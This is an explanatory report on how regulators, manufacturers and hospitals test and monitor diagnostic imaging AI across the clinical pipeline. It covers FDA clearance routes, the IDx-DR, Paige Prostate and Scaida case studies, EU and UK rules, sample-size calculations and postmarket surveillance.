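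Combining a few true diagnoses with many estimated ones can shorten the wait. For example, a second model might estimate that the tool is wrong on 12% of 10,000 recent images. On 200 images that specialists have checked, the second model estimates 11%, but the true error rate is 15%. Adding that 4-point difference to the first estimate gives 16%. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses estimated labels to raise alarms sooner. Its image tests used ordinary photographs with added noise, so it is unclear how well the method would work with medical devices.

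An alarm also has to help someone find the cause. In an example from *FMMO* (2026), testing one variable at a time missed a subtle drift in age. Testing all the variables together can find such a drift but doesn't show which variable changed. The paper recommends combining these tests with estimates of performance and checks for changes in the model's explanations.

The choice of performance measure also matters. Guan and colleagues describe a study of seven models that predicted sudden kidney damage. Over nine years, the models continued to rank patients about as well as before, but their predicted probabilities became less accurate.

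An expert group hosted by the UK's medicines regulator recommends setting two thresholds for drift in advance, one for a warning and a higher one for action (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026, *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*). The group says investigators should first check whether performance has fallen, then look for changes in the patients or measurements, and finally review how people assign diagnoses. A sudden, large drift in a diagnostic tool may justify suspending it, while a small, slow one may need only closer monitoring. But it is hard to check performance without recent diagnoses, and the paper lists reliable detection with few or late diagnoses as an unsolved problem.

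## How much of the clinical pipeline do regulators test before approval?

Regulators rarely test AI tools themselves. The manufacturer runs the tests and submits the results, and the regulator decides whether those results are good enough. How much of the clinical pipeline the tests cover depends largely on the type of product and its route to market.

### Three routes to the US market

The FDA sorts devices by risk and has three main routes to market. Most AI tools take the 510(k) route, in which the maker has to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a similar device already legally on sale. Makers of low- or moderate-risk devices with no suitable predicate can use the De Novo route. When the FDA grants a De Novo request, it creates a new category of device with its own rules, called special controls, and later products can cite the first device as their predicate.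 Premarket approval is the strictest route and is mainly for devices that could cause serious harm.

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 691 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by July 2023. Of these, 668 went through the 510(k) route, 20 through De Novo and 3 through premarket approval.

The 510(k) route doesn't require new clinical evidence for every device, and Lin and colleagues warn that small risks can build up from one generation to the next. In an invented example, if a tool with a sensitivity of 92% is followed by five products, each 2 points less sensitive than its predicate, the last will have a sensitivity of 82%. Borfitz (2026) reports in *Global Effort to Overhaul Regulatory Framework for AI Medical Devices* that researchers tracing these chains of predicates followed a recent one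 back to a device already on sale in 1976, when the modern system began.

Makers usually submit software documentation and the tool's results on stored recordings. Lin and colleagues found 305 public summaries that reported when the data were collected. In 252 of them, all the data came from existing records, in 49 the maker collected new data for the study, and 4 used both. By the time an image is stored, someone has already prepared the patient, operated the device and perhaps discarded the worst pictures, so a test on stored images can't show how often those steps go wrong.

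### One camera and newly trained operators

IDx-DR, which detects diabetic retinopathy, shows how much a premarket trial can cover. In April 2018 it became the first AI system in any medical specialty that the FDA authorised to give a result without a doctor reading the image. The authorisation covers its use with only one camera model, the Topcon NW400, according to the FDA's *De Novo Summary (DEN180001)*.

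*IDx-DR*, a copy of the FDA's summary published by the consulting firm Innolitics, describes the trial behind the decision. IDx-DR's developer enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The camera operators had never photographed an eye and received one four-hour training session. After the operators got a result from IDx-DR, a professional photographer took a more complete set of pictures with a different camera. Three expert readers graded those pictures without seeing the AI's result.

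IDx-DR flagged 173 of the 198 patients with more than mild retinopathy (87.4%) and cleared 556 of the 621 without it (89.5%). The usually quoted figures, a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, are estimates that correct for how the company recruited patients. For part of the study, it sought out people with high blood sugar, who are more likely to have serious retinopathy. Both estimates exceeded their targets of 85% and 82.5%, but the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true sensitivity could be below its target.

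Unlike many studies of eye-screening software, the trial recorded what happened to bad pictures. About 65% of patients got through the imaging on the first attempt, and 23.6% needed pupil-dilating drops. Even after retakes and drops, 38 patients had pictures that IDx-DR rated insufficient, and 10 of them had the disease. By the formula for refusals in the previous section, 183 of 208 diseased patients (88.0%) reach care if the clinic refers everyone without a result and they all attend, compared with 173 (83.2%) if it sends them home. Under the product's warnings, clinics should retest or refer these patients.

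Another 35 patients had no complete reference grading. In the worst case given in the FDA's summary, where all of them had the disease, sensitivity falls to 80.7%.

A clinic that skipped the pupil-dilating drops could expect many more failures than the trial's 4%. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (Hanhart, Celi and colleagues, 2026) reports that 12% to 43% of images are ungradable in routine use with cameras that don't require drops, compared with 3.4% when staff dilate the pupils.

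The company also checked whether the result depended on the operator or the individual camera. Three operators photographed 24 patients with two NW400 cameras, repeating the procedure ten times for each patient. IDx-DR rejected five of the 240 sets of pictures. Among the rest, its answer changed only once, for one patient. This is good evidence of consistency between two units of one model, but the study included no other models.

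Restricting the product to the NW400 makes tests on other camera models unnecessary, as long as clinics respect the restriction. However, the restriction does not specify a version of the camera's internal software, which can also change. The mammography upgrade in Scotland showed how much a software change can matter.

The trial measured how well the results agreed with expert graders and did not follow patients afterward. The summary contains no data on whether referred patients saw a specialist or kept more of their sight.

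### A tool trained on one slide scanner and authorised for another

Paige Prostate, which the FDA authorised through the De Novo route in 2021, marks the spot on a biopsy slide that looks most like cancer. A pathologist examines the slide first, then looks at the AI's suggestion and makes the diagnosis. The FDA's *De Novo Summary (DEN200080)* restricts the tool to slides scanned on the Philips Ultra Fast Scanner.

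Innolitics' *Paige Prostate*, a copy of an FDA summary, reports that the developers had trained the tool on 33,543 images from a different scanner, the Aperio AT2, so they had to show that it still worked on Philips images. It had a sensitivity of 94.5% and a specificity of 94.0% on 728 slides, all from one Philips scanner. A result on a cancer slide counted as a success only if the tool detected the cancer and marked the right place.

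The slides came from a US centre and 217 other sites around the world, so the test covered a fairly wide range of the ways laboratories prepare tissue. The tool raised false alarms on 6 of 183 benign slides from the US centre (3.3%) and 19 of 234 from the other sites (8.1%). Since one scanner made all the images, differences between scanners can't explain the gap. According to the summary, the false alarms came from pen marks, other artefacts, and blur where the tissue varied in thickness, and the two groups of slides may have differed because of their patients and preparation.

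A smaller study used three Philips scanners, each with its own operator. The tool gave the right answer on all three scans for all 35 cancer slides, but for only 30 of 36 benign slides (83%). Much of this variation probably didn't come from changing scanners, because when one operator scanned the same slides three times on one machine, the tool was right every time for only 32 of the 36 benign slides (89%). All three scanners were at the US centre, so the study didn't test scanners maintained and operated by other laboratories.

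In the main clinical study, 16 pathologists read 527 slides with and without the tool. With it, their average sensitivity rose from 89.5% to 96.8%, and their specificity hardly changed. The study therefore tested how doctors respond to the AI's output, which the IDx-DR trial didn't need to do. But the company left out slides with blur, folded tissue or other scanning problems, even though blur had caused some of the false alarms in the accuracy study. A laboratory can expect similar results if it rescans every bad slide, but may see more false alarms otherwise.

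Authorizations for these types of product commonly name a single input device. AEYE Health's retinal system, cleared in 2022, is also restricted to the Topcon NW400, according to its Innolitics entry. A later prostate tool, ArteraAI Prostate, uses slide images from the same Philips scanner model as Paige Prostate, according to the FDA.

### Any scanner that meets the file standard

Radiology tools often accept images from a much wider range of machines. In November 2025 the FDA (2025) cleared Scaida BrainCT-ICH, which looks for bleeding in head CT scans and alerts radiologists so they can read urgent scans sooner. It accepts images from any device that complies with the DICOM file standard.

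DICOM doesn't require a particular dose, slice thickness or reconstruction kernel. In the Tianjin lung study, changing the kernel alone cut a commercial tool's sensitivity by more than half, though both kernels can produce valid DICOM files.

Scaida's maker tested it on 294 stored scans from three US institutions and found a sensitivity of 86.7% and a specificity of 88.7%. GE machines produced 53.4% of the scans, Toshiba 36.7% and Siemens 9.9%. The public summary doesn't give separate results for each scanner brand, so readers can't tell whether sensitivity or specificity differed between them.

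About 188 of the scans showed bleeding, and Scaida missed about 25 of those. If bleeding was equally common in each maker's scans, about 19 of the 188 came from Siemens machines. Scaida could have missed all 19 and still had an overall sensitivity of 86.7%. That is very unlikely, but a moderate failure on Siemens scans could easily go unnoticed. The summary lists no scans from Philips, although a DICOM-compliant Philips scanner would meet the specification.

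The company wrote in its summary that "Clinical tests were not conducted", because it considered the other evidence enough to show equivalence to the predicate. That evidence did not include a trial in which hospitals used the tool on new patients. The lower standard is easier to defend here than it would be for IDx-DR, because Scaida never removes a scan from the queue and a radiologist still reads every one. If it misses a bleed, the patient doesn't get a faster reading. The harm could be greater if the radiologist came to trust the absence of an alert, which is why the tool's instructions require a full reading of every scan.

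Other radiology summaries include more detail about the input. The FDA (2026) clearance summary for Annalise Enterprise, which looks for signs of stroke on head CT scans, gives separate results for thin and thick slices. The table compares results at thresholds with similar specificity.

| Slice thickness | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.5 mm | 88.5% | 87.5% |
| Over 1.5 mm, up to 5 mm | 83.4% | 87.0% |
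| Up to 1.5 mm | 86.1% | 91.4% |
| Over 1.5 mm, up to 5 mm | 78.1% | 91.9% |

The tool finds 5 fewer of every 100 strokes on thick slices than on thin ones at a specificity of about 87%, and 8 fewer at about 92%. A hospital that sends thick slices can therefore estimate how many more strokes the tool will miss. Annalise has a separate model that uses pixel data to select which of a patient's image series to analyse. Such a model could prevent some of the errors caused when a file-transfer rule sends the wrong version of a scan.

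For another tool that detects bleeding on head CT, an Innolitics entry reports no statistically significant differences by slice thickness, scanner maker or number of detector rows. A test with few scans from one maker can miss a real difference, so readers also need the number of scans in each group to interpret this result.

The next table shows which steps of the pipeline the public summaries cover for the three main examples.

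| Step | IDx-DR | Paige Prostate | Scaida BrainCT-ICH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing the patient or sample | Yes, including drops | Existing slides from many laboratories | Existing scans |
| Device | One named model, two units compared | One named model, three units compared | Any DICOM-compliant CT scanner; scans from three makers |
| Operator | Beginners with four hours' training | Three operators, each on a different scanner | Not reported |
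| Poor recordings | Counted, retaken and reported | Left out of the study with pathologists | Not reported |
| File transfer | Used live in the trial | Pathologists used the intended viewer | Software checks only |
| Person using the result | Not tested | 16 pathologists | Not tested |
| Effect on patients' health | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

The product that accepts the most devices has the least public evidence about them. One reason is that the tools have different roles. IDx-DR gives a result on its own, while Scaida only changes the order in which radiologists read scans. Three products can't represent the whole market, though, and even two tools in the same category can differ a lot in what their summaries report, as with Annalise.

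### What 691 public summaries leave out

Lin and colleagues looked for the basic facts of each study in the FDA's public summaries.

| Reported in the summary | Devices (of 691) |
|---|---|
| Study design | 368 (53.3%) |
| Number of test sites | 127 (18.4%) |
| Sensitivity | 166 (24.0%) |
| Specificity | 152 (22.0%) |
| Data from a randomised trial | 6 (0.9%) |
| Patient outcomes, such as survival | 3 (0.4%) |

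The other 323 summaries (46.7%) did not report a study design. Among summaries that gave the number of sites, the median was four. The number of sites is only a rough guide to the variety of devices, because four hospitals could own machines from four different manufacturers or all have the same one. The review checked whether the AI tools' makers had reported results separately by sex, age, race and similar traits, which 60 had done. Its published results include no such count for scanners or cameras, so we can't tell from them how many of the 691 tools had been tested on more than one.

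Summaries of devices cleared from 2021 onwards were more likely than earlier ones to state when the data were collected (52.4%, up from 39.4%), but less likely to report the results of a safety assessment (13.4%, down from 36.8%).

Makers submit far more to the FDA than they publish, so a fact missing from a summary may still be in the file the agency reviewed. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that summaries may be incomplete. The 46.7% therefore measures what the public can see, and it doesn't mean that the FDA cleared almost half of these devices without a study. But hospitals have to choose products using the public information. If a summary doesn't name the scanners, they have to ask the vendor or test the tool locally.

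Brief summaries are less likely to explain the lack of evidence on patients' health, because a company with a successful trial has good reason to publicise it. A newer analysis described by Borfitz found that only three of 1,357 AI devices had been tested on whether they improved patients' health. The analysis proposes that makers first test a tool on varied stored data, then on at least 500 new patients around the time of clearance, and later on at least 2,000 patients at several centres. Testing on 500 patients would not guarantee that the input came from a variety of devices, since a busy hospital could examine them all on one scanner.

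### What the FDA asks about devices and image quality

The strictest FDA rules on input are the special controls for particular categories, which are legally binding. The controls for the category created for IDx-DR require makers to describe how the camera's characteristics affect performance and to set minimum specifications. Their clinical data must measure how much results vary with the user and the camera. Makers must also provide a training programme on taking good pictures, test whether the training works, and warn users about anything in the imaging that reduces quality. Every later product in the category must meet the same rules, so the first De Novo decision can set the standard for a whole type of AI.

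The controls for pathology software like Paige Prostate are similar. The training data must include the expected differences in tissue preparation, and makers must measure variation within and between scanners, between operators and between sites. The label must describe situations in which the tool may fail, such as poor image quality.

The FDA's regulation for radiology triage tools such as Scaida and Annalise requires a description of compatible imaging hardware, imaging protocols and specifications for input images. It also requires a summary of results by relevant factors, including imaging equipment, but doesn't set a minimum number of scanner models.

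The FDA's general advice for AI devices is less binding. Its January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, covers a product's whole life. The draft asks makers to explain what data their tool takes in and to test it on data that reflect the intended patients and conditions of use. Like the pulse oximeter guidance discussed earlier, it would not be legally binding even once final.

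After clearance, a maker that wants to change its tool significantly normally has to submit it again. Since a change in the law in December 2022, the FDA has been able to approve some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. According to the FDA's guidance on these plans, which it finalised in December 2024, a plan has three parts:

1. a description of the planned changes,
2. the method for developing, testing and introducing them, including the results that each change must achieve,
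3. an assessment of their benefits and risks.

A company could use such a plan to add a second camera. In an example with invented numbers, it might commit to photographing 300 patients with both cameras and to adding the new one only if sensitivity falls by no more than 2 points. If the test succeeds, the company can update the product without another submission. In 2018, IDx had a simpler protocol that defined which changes to its algorithm would require a new submission.

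These plans cover changes a company makes to its own product. A camera or scanner has its own clearance, and its maker can change its software separately. The NW400, for instance, has been cleared since September 2014, and its FDA database entry shows no authorised change control plan. FDA rules require a scanner's maker to review its software upgrades, but an AI vendor whose tool uses the images may not hear about them. A change control plan could let the vendor issue a new threshold quickly, but the vendor would first have to learn from some other source that the images had changed.

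### Requirements in the EU and the UK

Most makers of diagnostic AI in the EU must pay an independent organisation, called a notified body, to check their devices against the Medical Device Regulation, as the EU has no central agency that clears AI devices. When a device is used with other equipment, the regulation requires the whole combination to be safe and perform as specified. Software makers must also state the minimum hardware and network their product needs. Pathology tools fall under a parallel regulation for laboratory tests. Neither regulation specifies how many cameras or scanners a maker must test on.

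Outsiders have a harder time finding out what European makers tested. The Medical Device Regulation requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and for devices in the highest risk class, which leaves out most imaging AI. A European review like that of Lin and colleagues would have much less public information to draw on.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" AI, which includes medical AI that needs a notified body's assessment. Three of these duties bear directly on input:

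- Developers have to use data that suit the setting in which the system will work.
- The system has to withstand errors and inconsistencies in its surroundings as far as possible.
- An organisation that uses the system and controls its input data has to make sure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose.

The last duty could apply to a hospital that decides which version of a CT scan to send to an AI tool. US clearance, by contrast, mainly places duties on manufacturers. The Act also lets manufacturers plan changes in advance, much as the FDA does. A change covered by the original assessment doesn't require a new assessment.

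None of these duties applies to medical devices yet. They were due to take effect in August 2027, but a 2026 law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of these duties would not apply directly. Until the duties apply, the main requirements for input still come from the device regulations.

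The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) oversees devices under 2002 regulations based on older EU rules. These place some diagnostic software in the lowest risk class, where makers can declare their own compliance. The MHRA plans to move much of this software into higher classes, which would require independent assessment. Great Britain also accepts many devices with the EU's CE mark, so a tool may reach British hospitals based on a European assessment.

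Recent changes to British regulation have focused mainly on what happens after a device is sold. Since June 2025, manufacturers have had to meet stricter requirements for collecting and analysing safety data from devices in use. The MHRA also runs AI Airlock, where it works with companies on the problems of testing particular AI products. In September 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare. The drift thresholds described in the previous section are recommended but not legally required.

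In England, some of the firmest control over input devices comes from the health service rather than the regulator. The NHS Diabetic Eye Screening Programme keeps a list of approved cameras, so a software vendor that wants to work with it knows in advance which cameras to test its software with.

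## Could any testing regime cover the full clinical pipeline?

No premarket trial can cover every combination of device, software, settings and operator an AI tool will be used with, because there are too many and manufacturers keep adding new ones. Regulators, companies and hospitals therefore have to decide which combinations to test, when to test them and who pays.

### Sixty combinations

Suppose that a tool has a sensitivity of 90%, and its maker wants to estimate this to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. The number of diseased patients it needs is

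1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² ≈ 138.

The 1.96 comes from the bell curve, in which 95% of estimates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. If 1% of people screened have the disease, the maker has to screen about 13,800 people to find 138 who have it.

That covers one combination. If customers use ten devices with three software versions and two imaging protocols, there are 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 combinations. Testing all 60 separately would take about 8,300 diseased patients, and finding them would mean screening about 830,000 people. These combinations still leave out much of the pipeline. Testing with both new and experienced operators, pupils with and without drops, and full and compressed files would multiply the total by eight, to 6.6 million people.

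Many combinations behave alike, though, so not every one needs its own trial. If each device, software version and protocol raises or lowers sensitivity by a fixed amount, whatever the other two are, the maker has to estimate only 13 quantities: a starting sensitivity, nine differences between devices, two between software versions and one between protocols. Each patient helps to estimate several of these at once, so about 13 × 138, or 1,800, diseased patients spread evenly over the 60 combinations give roughly the same precision for every combination.

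This is too generous, because one manufacturer's third software version is unrelated to another's. If each of the 30 device-software pairs has its own effect, and only the protocol's effect is the same everywhere, the maker has to estimate 31 quantities.

| What the maker assumes | Diseased patients | People screened at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; it tests all 60 combinations separately | 8,300 | 830,000 |
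| The protocol has the same effect everywhere | 4,300 | 430,000 |
| Device, software and protocol all have fixed effects | 1,800 | 180,000 |

Testing each change to the clinical pipeline separately can miss failures, because one change can alter the effect of another. Suppose a bright lesion has a value of 200 in an image, the tissue around it has a value of 180, and the file cannot store anything above 255. A new camera that makes everything 20% brighter gives 240 and 216, so the lesion is still visible. New software that brightens the old camera's images by 20% gives the same result. Together they would give 288 and 259, so the file stores 255 for both and the lesion disappears.

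Scanning the same 138 cancer slides on every scanner, or processing the same CT data in several ways, would also reduce the number of patients needed. But this doesn't work for most X-rays, and nobody can test software versions that haven't been written yet.

### Approving a tool with named devices only

The FDA took this approach with IDx-DR and Paige Prostate, authorising each for a single model of camera or slide scanner. The strongest argument for it is that the evidence matches what clinics will use. In the example above, fixing the device and the protocol leaves only three software versions to test. IDx-DR's trial had results for 198 patients with the disease, which is enough to test one combination at this precision but not two.

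The restriction most harms clinics that cannot afford the named device. In the Brazilian study described earlier, a refurbished Canon camera cost almost three times as much as a refurbished Nikon. If the FDA had authorised a tool only for the Canon, a clinic with the Nikon would have to go without the tool or use it on a camera for which nobody had measured its accuracy. The clinic's patients may also have no eye specialist nearby.

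Upgrades like the one in Scotland can also undo the protection, unless the authorisation names the software version too. If it does, each upgrade would take the AI out of use until someone retested it, and hospitals might delay upgrades they need for other reasons.

### Testing a stated range, with simulated scanners

A maker can instead state the range of equipment and settings its tool accepts and test across that range, especially at the extremes. If a tool works on 1 mm and 5 mm slices, it will probably work on 3 mm slices. More clinics can then use the tool, and buyers can check their own equipment against the stated range. However, the range covers only the differences the maker thought of.

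Simulation could fill some of the gaps, and the most promising recent evidence comes from Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*. Developers often test a model by making its images brighter, sharper or more blurred. The team instead trained a generative model to produce the picture that another scanner might have made of the same patient. It does this in three steps:

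1. It computes a set of hidden values that describe the image, given the scanner that made it.
2. It replaces the label for that scanner with the label for another.
3. It draws a new image from the same hidden values and the new label.

Keeping the hidden values is meant to preserve the patient's anatomy. The team also changed the patient's recorded sex in the same way. It then trained ordinary networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from one group, such as Philips scanners, and tested them on both simulated and real images from the other. It measured performance by average precision, which is high when the images with the highest scores show the disease.

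The table shows how closely the simulated changes in performance followed the real ones. A correlation of 1 means they lie on a straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

| What changed | Simulated images | Best simple alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner, chest X-ray | 0.93 | 0.30 |
| Recorded sex, chest X-ray | 0.85 | About 0.47 |
| Both, chest X-ray | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| Scanner, mammography | 0.69 | Weaker |

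The correlation of 0.95 is high, but the simulation could still be wrong about the size of the losses. If the real losses were 2, 4 and 6 points and the simulated ones were 1, 2 and 3, the correlation would be 1. In mammography, where the task was to grade breast density rather than find cancer, the simulation usually predicted the direction of the change correctly but understated the losses. For the Senograph 2000D scanner, its average error was 0.031, barely better than the 0.033 to 0.040 of the simple alterations.

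The chest X-ray results also come from a few very different situations. Models tested on Philips images got worse, while models tested on images from the other maker, IDC, improved. The simulation can achieve a high correlation just by distinguishing these two cases, even if it cannot predict which of two models will perform better on the same scanner.

A second measure, Kendall's tau, suggests that it could not. Tau is the share of all pairs of results that the simulation puts in the right order, minus the share it puts in the wrong order. The scanner test had 18 results, nine for each direction, which form 153 pairs. Of those, 81 pair a result from one direction with a result from the other. If the simulation got all 81 right and ordered the other 72 at random, tau would be 81/153, or 0.53. Stammel and colleagues report 0.49. This calculation assumes that the results for the two directions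 don't overlap, which the published averages suggest but do not prove. Tau was higher, at 0.83, when the scanner and sex changed together.

The largest practical limit is that the generative model was trained on images from the scanners it imitated, so it could not have simulated the Scottish upgrade before the upgraded machines had produced any images. The training images did not need diagnoses, so a maker could use ordinary hospital archives. The model also covers only the step from patient to image, and no radiologists have yet judged whether the simulated images are realistic.

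### Testing in every hospital, repeatedly

Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, argue that good results in one or two places can't establish whether a model works elsewhere, because patients and measurement procedures vary between places and change over time. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced*, want each hospital to test a model on its own data before using it and at intervals afterward.

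Their proposal starts with the hospital's past records. The model then runs in silent mode, analysing current patients without showing staff its answers, and the hospital compares those answers with the patients' diagnoses. The developer can use the same data to adjust the model to the hospital.

The main advantage of a silent test is that a hospital has to test only the combination it has. The test also includes the local operators, file transfers and software settings, which a manufacturer's test on stored images leaves out. Fornell's *American College of Radiology expands tools to help practices evaluate imaging AI* quotes Wald, who speaks for the college, as saying that AI does not necessarily work in a practice as it did in premarket testing.

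Youssef and colleagues go further and suggest that a model which predicts hospital readmissions equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai should raise suspicion, because care differs so much between those cities. This is convincing for models that learn from how staff deliver care, but less so for models that read images, since a retinal haemorrhage is the same in all three cities. An image model that works everywhere remains a sensible aim, though differences between cameras make it hard to achieve.

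The main obstacle is collecting enough labelled cases. A hospital that screens 3,000 people a year at a prevalence of 1% sees 30 diseased patients a year, so it would take more than four and a half years to collect the 138 needed for an estimate within 5 points. An estimate within 10 points would need about 35 patients, which would still take more than a year. If the software were upgraded during that time, the hospital would have to start again. Using past records would be faster, but they may come from old equipment, as the thresholds in the London mammography trial did.

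Local testing also repeats a lot of work. If 1,000 hospitals each tested a model on 138 diseased patients, they would need 138,000 patients in total, compared with about 8,300 for a central test of all 60 combinations. If a developer also adjusted its model for each hospital, there would be 1,000 versions, and results from one would be weaker evidence about the others.

Someone also has to pay for the staff who do this. In comments to the FDA, the American College of Radiology (2026) pointed out that US radiology providers receive no dedicated payment for validating or monitoring AI. Large institutions may be able to absorb the cost, but most practices will have to rely on the manufacturer's assurances. The clinics with the least suitable equipment may therefore be unable to check whether it works with the AI.

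The American College of Radiology is trying to make local testing more routine. At its 2026 annual meeting, its council approved the *ACR SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence*, which describes good practice for acceptance testing, done locally before a tool is used, and for monitoring afterwards. The document doesn't solve the shortage of money or confirmed diagnoses.

### Moving the effort to after the sale

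Postmarket surveillance can cover devices and software that did not exist when the maker ran its trial. In *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, a paper for the Paragon Health Institute, Coleman and Pencina (2025) argue that premarket review is still necessary but not sufficient for AI. They want extra surveillance only for tools whose output is unpredictable and whose errors could cause meaningful harm, to reduce costs and keep AI affordable for smaller hospitals. Pencina also co-wrote the case for local validation.

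They propose two kinds of check. Tools that keep learning after sale would be retested on the maker's original test data at increasing intervals. For tools with built-in randomness, hospitals' computer systems would collect errors and other signs of trouble. Hospitals that use the same tool would share summary results in a registry.

The proposal only partly addresses the problem of changing devices. Coleman and Pencina use "unpredictability" to mean giving different answers to identical input. A fixed model that goes wrong because a new scanner has changed its input is predictable in this sense. Rerunning the original test data would not reveal the problem, because the model would give the same answers to the old images. The registry is more useful, since it could show that hospitals with one kind of scanner get unusual results.

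In a more radical proposal, Harrison.ai, a radiology AI company, petitioned the FDA in October 2025 to let companies with an earlier clearance sell certain new radiology tools without another 510(k) review. In return, the companies would have to monitor the tools after sale and supply them only to sites that trained their users. In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, Harrison.ai says it never meant to reduce safeguards and wanted doctors to get more comprehensive diagnostic support.

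On 1 April 2026, the FDA refused the petition for a radiology AI 510(k) exemption. Carey reports the agency's reasons in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. The petition claimed that radiologists readily notice when such a tool's performance changes, but the FDA replied that nobody may know the true diagnosis until after the tool has misled someone. For instance, a doctor who sees a suspicious spot on a mammogram often cannot tell whether the AI is right without a biopsy. The petition also gave the FDA no way to assess each company's monitoring plan.

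The agency also had evidence that its reviews find problems. It had put on hold every 510(k) application it cleared under one product code over several years, in each case partly because of weaknesses in the performance tests or their results. Many of the applications came from companies that already had a similar product on the market. This is a good reason to doubt that experienced companies can do without review, though it doesn't prove that any of the tools would have harmed patients.

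The Radiological Society of North America also opposed the exemption as inadequate and potentially harmful. The American College of Radiology objected that exempt tools would no longer have public 510(k) summaries, which are often the only place a hospital can find out which scanners the maker tested the tool on.

Surveillance also finds a fault only after it has affected patients. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people a month, ten of whom have the disease, and a new camera lowers the tool's sensitivity from 90% to 70%. The tool will miss two more patients every month. If missed cases come to light a year later, the camera will have caused about 24 of them before the first is discovered. Incident reports are a poor safeguard because such errors seldom look like malfunctions.

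Pooling results can shorten the delay. If fifty hospitals each have three confirmed cases on the same scanner software, together they have 150, enough for the precision described above. The American College of Radiology asked the FDA, if it granted the exemption, to require participation in an independent national registry with separate results for technical subgroups. The college runs such a registry, Assess-AI, so it would benefit from the requirement.

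The registry is still small. Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* reports that four health systems were fully live in it and dozens more were joining. The FDA could not easily do the registry's work instead. It can order a manufacturer to study a device already on the market, but Coleman and Pencina report that the agency considers its authority limited and its resources inadequate for much more surveillance.

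### What hospitals can monitor now

*Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), guidance from the Royal College of Radiologists, gives British radiology departments fairly detailed instructions. A department should keep an inventory of its AI tools and name someone responsible for monitoring them. UK radiation rules already require a list of software that helps to interpret images made with ionising radiation, including each product's current version and installation year. The required details do not include the scanner's software version, which a department also has to record if it wants to trace a change like the one in Scotland.

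The department should then check whether staff use the tool as intended, whether it processes all the right images promptly, and whether its findings are accurate. The first two can fail even when the algorithm is excellent. In a hypothetical case in the guidance, a radiographer notices a brain haemorrhage on a child's CT scan but doesn't alert anyone, assuming that the AI will. The AI isn't designed for children, so the scan waits for hours. According to DI Europe's *AI after deployment*, a consultant at a European radiology congress in 2026 described AI results that arrived after the radiologist had finished the report.

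The Royal College of Radiologists gives an example of how to audit the accuracy of AI that looks for a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. The simplest version reviews only the X-rays that the AI flagged, which shows how many flags were right but cannot find the cases it missed. A fuller version uses software to search radiologists' reports for the diagnosis, compares the reports with the AI's results and sends disagreements to an expert.

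The fuller audit still misses cases that the AI and the radiologist both overlooked, because it counts their agreement as correct. Suppose 100 patients have a collapsed lung. The radiologists find 90, the AI finds 80, and both miss the same eight. Only 92 cases appear in the audit, so it puts the AI's sensitivity at 80/92, or 87%, instead of 80%. Bad images make shared misses more likely, since disease that the software can't detect in a poor image may also be hard for the radiologist to see.

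Departments can run a more reliable check when the AI changes, because both versions can analyse the same scans. In one example from the guidance, the old and new versions of a tool that measures lung nodules disagreed on the number of nodules in 80% of cases, and their size measurements differed enough to alter follow-up in about 20% of patients. The guidance does not give the number of scans or show which version was more accurate, but staff needed to know about these differences before they relied on the new version.

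Practical experience at hospitals is still limited. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* is the PACS-AI team's own account of its open-source system for running imaging AI. Six Canadian hospitals have installed the system, but only two use it on current patients, and the other four mainly analyse old scans.

At the Montreal Heart Institute, three models that analyse X-ray videos of the heart's arteries were due to run 607 times between 6 June and 22 July 2026. They failed to run 92 times (15%), always because the files contained no suitable images. The system recorded a reason each time, so staff could tell a missing result from a normal one. A test on selected images would not have included these failures.

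Over 13 weeks, doctors at the institute rated 638 of the AI's reports, and 78% of the ratings were positive. Of the 140 negative ratings, 41 were for a missed finding and 19 for using the wrong set of images or confusing left and right. The 78% is not an estimate of accuracy, because the ratings covered only 14.9% of the reports and the team warns that doctors were more likely to look at results that were abnormal or that they disagreed with.

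The team also found that different versions of PyTorch, a common machine learning library, processed images differently and led to inconsistent results. The team now sends ten test examinations with each model, and a hospital must reproduce the expected predictions before using the model. Ten examinations are far too few to measure sensitivity, but they can reveal a software difference that alters every image, as can the stored reference file described earlier.

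### When one company's update changes another company's AI

Suppose a hospital's X-ray supplier installs new image-processing software, and another company's AI tool begins to miss cancers. The X-ray machine works as its maker intended and the AI is unchanged, but perhaps neither company has tested the new combination.

The AI's manufacturer has the clearest legal duty to look for the problem. UK law makes manufacturers responsible for monitoring their products after sale, and in the EU they must monitor performance for as long as the product is in use. But a manufacturer may not know that the images have changed. Hugh Harvey, a regulatory consultant, told the European congress that companies depend on hospitals for feedback and data on patients' outcomes. He said companies without such data risk losing their CE mark, which shows that a product may be sold in the EU (reported in DI Europe).

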